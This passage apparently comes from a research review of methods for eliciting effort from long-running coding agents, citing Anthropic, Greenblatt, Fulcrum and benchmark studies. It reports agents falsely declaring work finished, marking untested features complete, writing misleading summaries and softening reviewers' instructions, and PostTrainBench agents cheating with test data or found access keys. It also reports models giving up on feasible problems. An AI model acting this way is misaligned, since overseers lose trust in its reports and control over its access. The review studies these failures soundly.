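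Many developers use a much simpler scaffold called the Ralph Wiggum loop. The Pragmatic Engineer traces it to the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, who named it after a naive, eager boy in *The Simpsons*. A short script starts a coding agent with a prompt file and restarts it with the same file whenever it stops. According to Future AGI, each new instance has an empty context window and learns about earlier progress from the project's files and version history.

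The loop keeps the agent working, but the user still redirects it between rounds by watching how it fails and revising the prompt, according to *Ralph Wiggum as a Software Engineer* (2026), a summary of Huntley's article.

Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, an official plugin for Claude Code, instead uses a stop hook to intercept the agent's exit and send the same prompt again within the same session. Anthropic recommends it for well-defined projects with clear success criteria. Fulcrum's results suggest that this difference could matter, because Huntley's version resembles a handoff without a written summary, while the plugin keeps the old context, which makes it more like the "work harder" loop. On software, however, failing tests give the agent something new to react to each round, which might prevent the stagnation that Fulcrum saw.

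### What a person supplied to the C compiler project

A loop of this kind produced the C compiler that Greenblatt cites. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes how 16 instances of Opus 4.6 worked on the same code. Each instance ran in its own container. It claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with those of the other instances and ended its session. The loop then started a new one. No agent managed the others, and each usually picked the next most obvious problem.

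Over two weeks, the agents wrote a compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust, using nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000 in total. The compiler can build a bootable Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini does not describe writing any of this code by hand. He put most of his effort into the agents' environment. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to build and check open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic tests and stricter rules for accepting changes.

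He also adapted the tests to the agents' weaknesses. Long output would fill their context windows, so the tests printed only a few lines and stored the details in searchable log files. The agents couldn't tell how much time had passed and would run tests for hours, so he gave the test program a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the cases. Each agent got the same sample on every run, so it could tell when it had broken something, and different agents got different samples.

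Carlini's most important contribution may have been a way to divide the work of compiling the Linux kernel among agents. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could choose a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault probably lay in that remainder, and the script could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

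That changed the task more than it changed the agents' persistence. The agents had plenty of budget and were willing to work, but they had no way to find separate problems, and neither a stop hook nor a fresh context window would have given them one.

The project also had limits that better scaffolding didn't remove. Even with every optimisation turned on, the compiler produces slower code than GCC does with none. It has to call GCC for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, because Opus 4.6 couldn't make the necessary code small enough. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults, but the attempts often broke existing features. Opus 4.5 had earlier produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, so the project's success was also partly due to the newer model.

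Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM and Clang compilers, reviewed the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Lattner was generally impressed and argued, among other points, that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates implementation. Design and stewardship also describe Carlini's part in the project well.

### Developers' guidance on long runs

Anthropic has published two designs for single projects that last many hours. One, *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025), divides the work between an agent that prepares the project and a series of agents that write code. The preparing agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, a progress file, a code repository and a script that starts the program (AI Engineer, 2026). Each later session does a limited amount of work, updates the progress file and marks which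 features pass their tests.

The summary *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* lists the failures that the design responds to. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through. Later instances saw existing progress and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end. A feature list addresses the false claims of completion because the next instance can see which entries still fail.

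A later Anthropic post, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, describes a setup that adds a planner and an evaluator. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and grades it. Before starting on a feature, the coding agent agrees in writing with the evaluator on what will count as done. For one stage of a game-making program, that agreement had 27 criteria.

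With Opus 4.5, a single agent produced a game maker whose games didn't respond to input. The full scaffold produced one whose games were playable, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison covers only one request, and the person who built the scaffold judged the results. It also doesn't measure the elicitation gap at a fixed budget, although giving the single agent 20 times as much money might have changed little if it still declared the task finished.

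The evaluator needed a lot of human work before it was useful. At first it would find a real fault, reason that it was minor, and approve the program. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and revised its prompt. He still found it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the coding agent critical of its own work. In a related experiment on web design, he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so earlier versions are worth keeping when an agent runs in a loop.

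Anthropic's advice on handoffs depends on the model. Compaction alone did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, and fresh instances were essential. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so the later scaffold could use one continuous session with compaction. But Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before its context window filled. Anthropic's scaffold gave the agent one feature at a time and failed any stage that fell below a set standard, which may have hidden the tendency Greenblatt saw on loosely specified projects.

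When Opus 4.6 came out, the Anthropic engineer removed the division into stages and reduced the evaluator to a single check at the end. He kept the planner, because the coding agent attempted less without it. He removed parts of the scaffold one at a time because an earlier attempt to cut many at once had failed and left him unsure which ones mattered. He thinks the evaluator is worth using only on tasks that the model can't yet do reliably alone. Greenblatt's experience with the checklist is another reason to retest a scaffold with each new model.

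In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. He thinks most of what Anthropic and Google have added makes such agents easier to recover, secure and monitor at scale.

### Abandoning a run that looks bad

A scaffold might save money by detecting early which runs will fail and restarting them. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 147,002 recorded runs in which agents built on open models tried to fix reported problems in code.

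A predictor of an agent's success can seem accurate just by recognising hard tasks. To rule this out, Srinivasan's team compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and measured how often each predictor scored the successful one higher. After 20,000 tokens, simple counts of the agent's actions and a small language model trained for the purpose both did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. By then, most agents in the largest dataset had run tests, but only a third had edited any code.

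The team then used the records to simulate restarts. In the simulation, a run that scored in the lower half after 20,000 tokens stopped, and another recorded attempt at the same task took its place. With 75,000 tokens in total, the replacement had 55,000 left. The agents solved fewer tasks in all four combinations of model and scaffold:

| Scaffold and model | Solved by continuing | Solved with predicted-failure restarts |
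|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

When a predictor can't tell good attempts at a task from bad ones, restarting gives the agent a new attempt that is no more likely to succeed and has less budget left. In 216 of 224 combinations of setting, token limit and threshold, letting runs continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting them. Restarting runs that were predicted to fail sometimes beat restarting runs at random by up to two percentage points, but almost entirely because it interrupted fewer runs on easy tasks.

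These were cold restarts, which throw away everything the agent has done. Srinivasan and colleagues cite another system, FailFast-RestartSmart, that keeps the abandoned run's code edits. With Qwen3.6-27B, that system raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while cold restarts reached only 66.8%. This helps explain why handoffs can work when cold restarts fail, since the fresh agent keeps the earlier work. In Fulcrum's experiment, the fresh agent also took over only after the first agent had chosen to submit.

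The simulated restarts were for ordinary repairs, with token limits far below those of the compiler project. On a project lasting days, a reviewer would have much more evidence that an approach was failing, and a late restart from saved work could be worthwhile.

### Interventions compared

| Intervention | What it changes | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that a high score is reachable | Effort and learning per label | GPT-5.5 rose from 0.133 to 0.412 in the Fulcrum Research experiment | Someone has to know what is reachable |
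| Tell the agent to be thorough | Meant to delay stopping | Little effect for either Greenblatt or Fulcrum | Agents ignore it |
| Repeat "work harder" in the same session | Meant to raise budget use | 13 of 15 runs claimed a plateau or exhaustion | Agents keep replying but stop working |
| Require 95% of the budget | Budget use | Agents spent nearly all their labels | They wasted many of them to reach the threshold |
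| Hand off to fresh instances, with the reachable-score prompt | Budget use and effort per label | Score rose from 0.47 to 0.85 | Higher token use, and a summary can pass on false claims |
| Compact the history often | Budget use and effort per label | Among the best results for Opus 4.6 | Compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic |
| Exit checklist with a stop hook | Skipped work | Helped Opus 4.5, as Redwood Research describes | False declarations; a very thorough version hurt Opus 4.6 |
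| Separate reviewer or evaluator | Detection of missing or faulty work | Found faults in Greenblatt's and Anthropic's projects | Leniency, and trust in misleading write-ups |
| Outer planner with fresh workers | Task size and recovery of skipped parts | Part of the setup that mostly solved Greenblatt's problem | Slower, more bloated work |
| Repeated prompt with strong tests | Persistence and direction | Carlini obtained a working C compiler | Agents got stuck until he divided the kernel task |
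| Cold restart after predicted failure | Which attempt gets the budget | Worse than continuing in 216 of 224 cases for Srinivasan and colleagues | Discards useful work |
| Restart that keeps code edits | Which attempt gets the budget, with earlier work intact | Solved tasks rose from 66.6% to 71.8% with Qwen3.6-27B | Tested on repairs, not on large projects |

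## How does a model eliciting itself differ from a human eliciting it?

Greenblatt and Carlini got more out of their agents because they noticed what was going wrong and changed the setup. A model that elicits itself would have to do this without them. The work divides into five jobs, which in the library migration would be:

- believing that more is possible, for example that the agent can convert all 140 files although it stopped at 60
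- holding a standard for "done", such as no file importing the old library and every test passing
- choosing a method, such as a stop rule or a separate instance for each folder
- noticing shortfall, here the 80 files that the agent's report left out
- controlling outside resources, which include the budget, fresh context windows and fine-tuning

A person can do these jobs, and so can the working instance (the one doing the task), a fresh instance of the same model, or a different model. For today's coding agents, they compare roughly as follows:

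| Job | Human | Working instance | Fresh instance, same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believing more is possible | May know what others have achieved | Often gives up on famous hard problems | Same training, but no history of failed attempts | May be more or less pessimistic |
| Holding a standard | Knows what the work is for | Tends to lower it to fit the work | Can reread the instructions afresh | Can do the same |
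| Choosing a method | Few, slow trials | Many fast trials, often of similar ideas | Can take a different approach | May know other methods |
| Noticing shortfall | Can't read everything | Overrates its own faulty work | Less biased, but shares blind spots | Shares fewer blind spots |
| Controlling resources | Sets the limits | Has what the scaffold allows | Has what the scaffold allows | Has what the scaffold allows |

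A human can hold the work to a better standard because they know how people will use it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the benchmark's automated tests with the judgement of project maintainers. It concludes that someone who takes benchmark scores at face value may overestimate how useful agents are without more elicitation or human feedback. A model may also lower the standard while it works. In the Redwood Research essay on misalignment, Greenblatt writes that models given a hard task with unclear constraints very often relax the constraints, don't always mention it, and solve an easier version that usually has no value.

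### The argument that a model can't check its own decision to stop

The main argument for expecting self-elicitation to work less well has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that stops early has in effect judged that the task is complete or that more work isn't worthwhile.
2. If nobody intervenes, the same model decides whether to reconsider, with the same history in its context window.
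3. Whatever distorted the decision to stop, such as a trained habit or a misread instruction, will also distort the decision about whether to reconsider.
4. The agent will therefore usually confirm its decision to stop, so self-elicitation will fail most often where it is most needed.

The argument doesn't cover every early stop, because an agent that stops to ask whether it should proceed hasn't judged that the work is complete. If stopping was a random slip, the agent will probably correct it on a second look, but a trained habit of stopping would persist.

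When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had finished, it usually answered immediately that it hadn't, which counts against the third premise. Unless it was only reacting to the suspicion in the question, the model could correctly judge that its work was unfinished once someone asked.

Greenblatt saw the same thing with a dataset of questions that each required several steps of reasoning. The model had put the answer to an intermediate step into the questions, which ruined them. When he asked to see some data, it showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

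These cases support the narrower claim that the agent can answer the question but doesn't ask it on its own. A scaffold could ask it automatically whenever the agent tries to stop. Greenblatt's stop hook did roughly that, and the agent still sometimes falsely declared that it had finished, possibly because the declaration let it end its session, whereas answering "yes" to Greenblatt's question had no such benefit. Asking automatically helps, but the agent may answer less honestly when the answer decides whether it can stop.

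### How models judge text they have just written

Controlled experiments show that models judge the same content differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors either in the user's message or in the part of the answer that the model had supposedly already written. The blind spot is the share of the model's accuracy that disappears when the error is in its own answer:

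blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user makes the error but in only 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about what is wrong, so these models could correct the error but needed something to prompt them.

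The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had made by themselves. When Tsui presented those mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Tsui also found that ordinary fine-tuning datasets contain almost no examples of self-correction, but the outputs used to train reasoning models contain many. A modern coding agent may therefore have a smaller blind spot.

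*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in code review. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench tasks and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers measured how often a working patch got a higher rating than a broken one (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The score was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a later turn of the conversation in which it had written it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

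The bias mainly raised the ratings of broken patches. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it. Starting a new conversation is therefore an easy improvement that doesn't require a different model.

### Reviewers that rely on the worker

A fresh instance doesn't have the worker's history, but someone has to tell it what to review. Greenblatt's agents sometimes gave their own reviewers instructions that were too soft, which he tentatively attributes to a general learned tendency to downplay problems.

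The agents' write-ups could mislead even a reviewer with strict instructions. Reviewers that found cheating often still overstated how much the project had accomplished.

Reviews also seemed to become less reliable when agents worked to satisfy them. On projects where the scaffold used regular reviews to decide what to do next, other reviewers were somewhat less accurate at judging quality. Greenblatt suspects that work shaped to pass one kind of review also becomes more likely to pass others.

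His agents also responded better to a human's hint than to a reviewer's explicit complaint. Part of the human's advantage may therefore come from authority, or from a trained habit of treating user messages as instructions. An experimenter could test this by sending the same complaint once as a reviewer's report and once as a user's message.

Greenblatt estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to his problems resolved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one. He thinks a general-purpose setup that didn't draw on his judgement would have worked less well.

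Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured same-model review on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that requires changes across several files. A reviewer built on the same model as the worker could read the code but not run it. It then estimated the probability that the patch was correct. Another version of the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs first:

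| Model | Patches that worked | Reviewer's average estimate | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

These reviewers could barely tell good patches from bad ones, even with a fresh context. Their result may be so far below the 0.99 in Khullar's experiment because their tasks were harder. A fresh context removes a model's bias towards its own text, but it doesn't help the model see faults that are too subtle for it.

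Asking reviewers to find bugs made them less overconfident. Across the three models, the share of failing patches that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. For example, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that failed an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, saw that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

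This kind of review cost about twice as much, and it didn't help every model distinguish good patches from bad. GPT-5.2-Codex became more pessimistic about both by about the same amount. The improvements for Gemini and Opus were not statistically significant with only 100 tasks.

### Adding reviewers that share a blind spot

If each of three independent reviewers misses 30% of faults, all three miss the same fault 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that 40% of faults fall into a blind spot that all three reviewers share, and that they miss 30% of the others independently. The share that gets past all three is then

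0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3³ ≈ 42%

More reviewers of the same kind could never reduce this below 40%.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of a shared blind spot, because each reviewer in the second case misses 58% of faults rather than 30%. If the shared blind spot instead covers 20% of faults and each reviewer misses 12.5% of the rest, each reviewer misses 30% overall. All three then miss about 20% of faults, which is still more than seven times the 2.7% for independent reviewers.

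Using a different model reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (about 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random) and 42% on another (about 13% at random). Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

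When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself, and underrated stronger models because it marked some of their correct answers wrong. A weaker reviewer could likewise tell a capable agent to fix code that was already right.

Some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions, counting only attempts where at least one of them was wrong. The rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs. Teams could therefore choose a reviewer by measuring how often it shares the worker's errors. But agreement between models from different companies doesn't prove that an answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree,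 Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered six of 46 science questions incorrectly.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the overlap, because they offer only a few wrong answers. Kaddour and colleagues give a more direct reason for caution. They asked three models to predict success before anyone attempted the coding tasks. All three predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With bug-finding prompts, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were right.

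### What models know about their own abilities

A model that elicits itself needs to know how likely it is to succeed and how much it could still improve. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models could predict their own success. Before attempting short Python tasks, every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most were better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve.

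In another experiment, models were offered nine coding jobs in a row, each a single task. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the researchers chose tasks so that it could do about half of them. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Every model made approximately rational choices given its own estimates of its chance of success, so the poor decisions came mainly from estimates that were too high.

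Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chances of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The study has no human baseline for these tasks, so it doesn't show whether people would judge their progress better.

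The newer experiment by Kaddour and colleagues instead found that Opus 4.5's estimates of success fell during the work. The average estimate was 58% after a quarter of the steps in a run, 37% halfway through and 17% after three-quarters. In fact, 27% of the runs succeeded. The estimates fell slightly more on successful runs than on failed ones, so a falling estimate did not indicate that a run would fail. When the same model reviewed a finished patch, however, its average estimate was 61%.

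The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't establish whether confidence generally rises or falls during a run. But Opus 4.5 could evidently be too pessimistic about unfinished work and too optimistic about a finished patch on a single set of tasks.

These opposite errors can both end a run early, as the earlier stopping formula, (1 − p) × r − p × b, makes clear. Suppose that the work really has a 40% chance of being right already (p), and that another round has a 25% chance of repairing faulty work (r) and a 3% chance of breaking correct work (b):

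| What the agent believes | p | r | Expected change from another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 40% | 25% | +13.8 points |
| The work is almost certainly done | 95% | 25% | −1.6 points |
| More work would achieve almost nothing | 40% | 1% | −0.6 points |

An agent stops too early if it wrongly believes that its work is done or that it can't do better. A failing test corrects the first belief, but it does little for an agent that already knows its work is inadequate and expects no improvement. That agent needs a reason to think it can do better, such as the reachable score that Fulcrum Research put in its prompt.

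### The model that needed encouragement

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a model that underestimated its own abilities. The model worked on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The version studied encrypts data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure the full cipher is. An Anthropic researcher built a scaffold in which Claude Mythos Preview could propose and test ideas, and asked the model to improve on the best known attack.

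Mythos Preview would not engage with the problem at first. It claimed that improvement was impossible, and it ended its first runs by writing that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and that they need a lot of prompting. In response, Mythos Preview rewrote the scaffold to tell its agents to look for new ideas, and it then found some for the six-round version of the cipher.

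The researcher next asked for an attack on seven rounds and sent three more substantive messages while the model worked. In the first, the researcher rejected the simple attacks the model was trying. When the model proposed switching to another cipher, the researcher answered "no we don't want to change the targets" and asked for something worth publishing. In the last message, the researcher asked again for hard findings. Three days later the model found the main idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use in practice.

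The researcher supplied the belief that more was possible and a standard for an acceptable result, but no cryptographic ideas. The model chose the method. This is an example of a human closing an elicitation gap without any expertise in the subject.

Anthropic describes a similar case in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about where a certain function equals zero. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member asked it to try again, mostly with messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result by raising the proven lower bound on the share of relevant zeros that lie where the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%.

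Anthropic thinks encouragement helped the model overcome some initial scepticism, which it may have learned from texts about the difficulty of open problems and the limits of AI. Neither account includes a run with the same budget but no encouragement, so the extra time may have mattered more than the encouragement. Anthropic also chose to publish successes. The same messages could keep an agent working on a hopeless problem, and the AES result alone cost about $100,000.

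The belief that an idea is feasible can also come from another instance of the model. In Anthropic's related work on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, two instances of Mythos Preview investigated the same idea. One rejected it too early, but the other found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it did. This is a counterexample to the claim that a model can never correct its own decision to stop. A second instance with a different history can reach a different judgement, although this works less well if nearly every instance has learned to underestimate what is feasible.

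In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Goedecke (2026) expects this pessimism to fade as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data. Developers could also train it away. That would help with ambitious problems, but it could make models more overconfident about finished work.

### Who controls the budget

The instance doing the task usually can't raise its own spending limit, and few agents have the means to fine-tune themselves. A scaffold may let the agent start fresh instances, but the agent still has to realise that this would help.

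*MISR* tested whether models from 2024 would notice such opportunities. In one task, an agent had to solve a long series of problems but could send only a limited number of messages, and the limit was set in a configuration file that it could edit. Other tasks included a setting that made the agent too slow and a calculator script with an obvious bug. The most capable models sometimes found the solution, but they did worse as the hints became less explicit, and none passed the hardest versions. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of whether current agents would find the file.

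A model eliciting itself needs permission as well as ability. A developer can decide to raise the limit from $20 to $100, but an agent that does so without authority overrides someone else's decision, even if the extra work would be worth the money. The developer can avoid this by letting the agent request more money or draw on a reserve under stated conditions.

### What models can do that human elicitors can't

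Models can test many approaches at once. In the second attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, about 60 instances worked for a day and a half, ran 2,400 commands and checked one another's work. Two instances developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 tried and failed to develop new ones. A human could hardly supervise that many attempts closely, and would probably have abandoned most of them sooner.

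Models can also read far more of the record than a human can. Mythos Preview wrote about a billion tokens during the AES work. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50,000 hours to read them. A human supervisor therefore has to rely on summaries, the kind of document that misled Greenblatt's reviewers. Model instances can read the full transcripts and look for skipped requirements.

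People can take longer to check a result than the model took to produce it. Mythos Preview developed the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because they could run it from start to finish.

Human testers also miss capabilities. Goedecke argues that this happened in Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models could not reliably solve larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1 had calculated that ten disks would take 1,023 moves and responded that listing them all by hand was impossible. Goedecke thinks the testers mistook a refusal to do the task for an inability to do it. He concedes that such a refusal can be hard to distinguish from a model taking its output limit into account. A tester could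 check by setting a high enough output limit for the full answer and asking the model to continue.

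## How well do models improve prompts and scaffolds for models?

Models can already do much of a human elicitor's work when someone gives them a score to improve. They do much worse when the score covers only part of what the user wants. Hardly any experiments test whether a model without a score notices that its own effort falls short.

Early automatic prompt optimisers gave the model little feedback. OPRO showed it earlier attempts with their scores, TextGrad gave it written criticism of the current version, and GEPA later added reflections on transcripts. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such methods used at most about 30,000 tokens of feedback per step, compared with up to 10 million in the paper's own system.

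### Rewriting a scaffold in a loop

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had GPT-5.4 improve a scaffold for GPT-5.4. The researchers chose the goal, a higher pass rate on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and the benchmark's tests supplied the score. At the start, the scaffold offered only a tool for running shell commands. Each round had five steps:

1. The agent attempts every task at least twice.
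2. A program checks whether the previous round's changes had the predicted effect, and reverts those that did not work.
3. A debugging instance reads the transcripts and reports why each task failed or succeeded.
4. An editing instance reads the reports and changes the scaffold's prompt, tools, memory or middleware (code that controls what happens between the agent's steps). For each change, it lists the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
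5. The program saves the new version for the next round to test.

In the library migration, the debugging instance might report that the agent stopped at file 60. The editing instance might then require the agent to search for remaining uses of the old library before ending a run. It could not change the tests, switch to another model or raise the reasoning budget.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. Among scaffolds designed by people, Codex scored 71.9% and Terminus 2 scored 62.9%. Codex stayed slightly ahead on the 30 hardest tasks.

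The gain of 7.3 points is probably an overestimate, because Lin's team picked the best version using the same 89 tasks on which it reports the result. On SWE-bench Verified, which wasn't used in the loop, the new scaffold solved 75.6% of 500 tasks and the original 75.2%, a difference of two tasks, though the new one used 12% fewer tokens. The new scaffold also improved the scores of three models from other companies by 5 to 10 points, so it wasn't fitted only to GPT-5.4, but that test reused the 89 tasks.

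### Which changes helped

To find out where the gain came from, Lin's team added each type of component to the original scaffold separately:

| Addition to the original scaffold | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 69.7% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% |
| Middleware | 71.9% |
| System prompt | 67.4% |
| All four | 77.0% |

The memory held 12 lessons from earlier mistakes. The new shell tool showed hints from files near the command the agent was running. GPT-5.4 also devised middleware, similar to Greenblatt's stop hook, that made the agent check its work once more before finishing. The system prompt had 79 lines of general rules.

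The separate gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full scaffold achieved. Several components pushed the agent to recheck its work, and on long tasks the repeated checks used up turns it needed. The loss from the system prompt amounts to about two of the 89 tasks and could be chance, but it fits other findings that general advice does little. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) found that giving agents a place to write down their reasoning had little effect, while structured tools made their results more consistent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, also emphasizes tools, middleware and memory.

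The editing instance was much better at predicting improvements than damage. It correctly predicted 51% of the tasks that improved, compared with about 11% for random guesses, but only 11% of the tasks that got worse, compared with 5% for random guesses. These misses were tolerable in the loop because the next round measured the damage. Without a score, the same model would have had little warning that a change was harmful.

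### Why the transcripts matter

Lee and colleagues had Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code, write scaffolds that a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, used to classify texts. Opus saw results on one set of examples during the search, and the researchers scored the finished scaffolds on a separate test set.

The best scaffold averaged 48.6% on the test questions, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the strongest earlier scaffold in the comparison. It scored higher than ACE at predicting criminal charges (45% vs. 29%) and identifying diseases from symptoms (87% vs. 78%), but lower on a chemistry task (14% vs. 16%).

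Lee's team also varied what Opus could read about earlier attempts. When Opus saw only the code and scores from those attempts, the median scaffold it wrote reached 34.6%. Adding summaries barely changed this (34.9%), but access to the full transcripts raised it to 50.0%. Summaries can leave out the details that explain a failure. In the most demanding setting, Opus read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

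In both experiments, one instance rewrote the scaffold and another did the tasks. A self-modifying agent instead edits the code it runs on. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trace such systems back to 2023 and note that later ones can also revise the procedure that proposes the changes. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a single 8-billion-parameter model both to edit its scaffold and to solve the tasks. The model performed about as well as *Meta-Harness* on text classification without a stronger model to propose the changes. This removes the outside elicitor, but the model still learns from a score that people designed.

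### Agents that train other models

An elicitor can also fine-tune the model. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, one benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on a single graphics processor. The agents had to find data, choose a method and run the training. They could measure their progress but were not allowed to train on the test questions.

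Four untrained base models averaged 7.5% across seven benchmarks. The best agent, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, raised this to 23.2%. Putting a few worked examples in the base models' prompts, without training, raised it to 18.1%.

As a human baseline, Rank's team used the versions trained by the models' own developers, which averaged 51.1%. The developers had more compute, since their training runs typically take thousands of processor hours, but they trained for broad usefulness, while each agent trained for one benchmark. That focus helped on narrow targets. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%.

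In one recorded run, Opus 4.5 made good use of a clock and a score while training Gemma to write code. Its first attempt, on about 203,000 examples, timed out 38% of the way through after nearly six hours. With less than four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run and measured a score of 28.7%. It then trained once more and reached 37.3% with 40 minutes left.

Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results separately for each base model, so they aren't comparable with the averages above. On Qwen3-4B, for example, GPT-5.5 raised the score from 4.5% to 27.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 36.5%, while the developer's own version scored 44.8%. Developers may also train models directly for this work, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates large numbers of practice tasks for that purpose.

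Some agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a finished model they had downloaded, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A human elicitor can cheat too, but a person who wants a better model has no reason to.

### Automated researchers compared with people

Two Anthropic studies gave teams of agents more open research problems. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to bring out a strong model's abilities with training labels from a weaker model, which are often wrong. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

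PGR = (S − S_weak) / (S_strong − S_weak)

S is the strong model's score after training with the method, S_weak is the weak model's score, and S_strong is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If these are 70%, 60% and 80%, the method recovers half of the gap between S_weak and S_strong.

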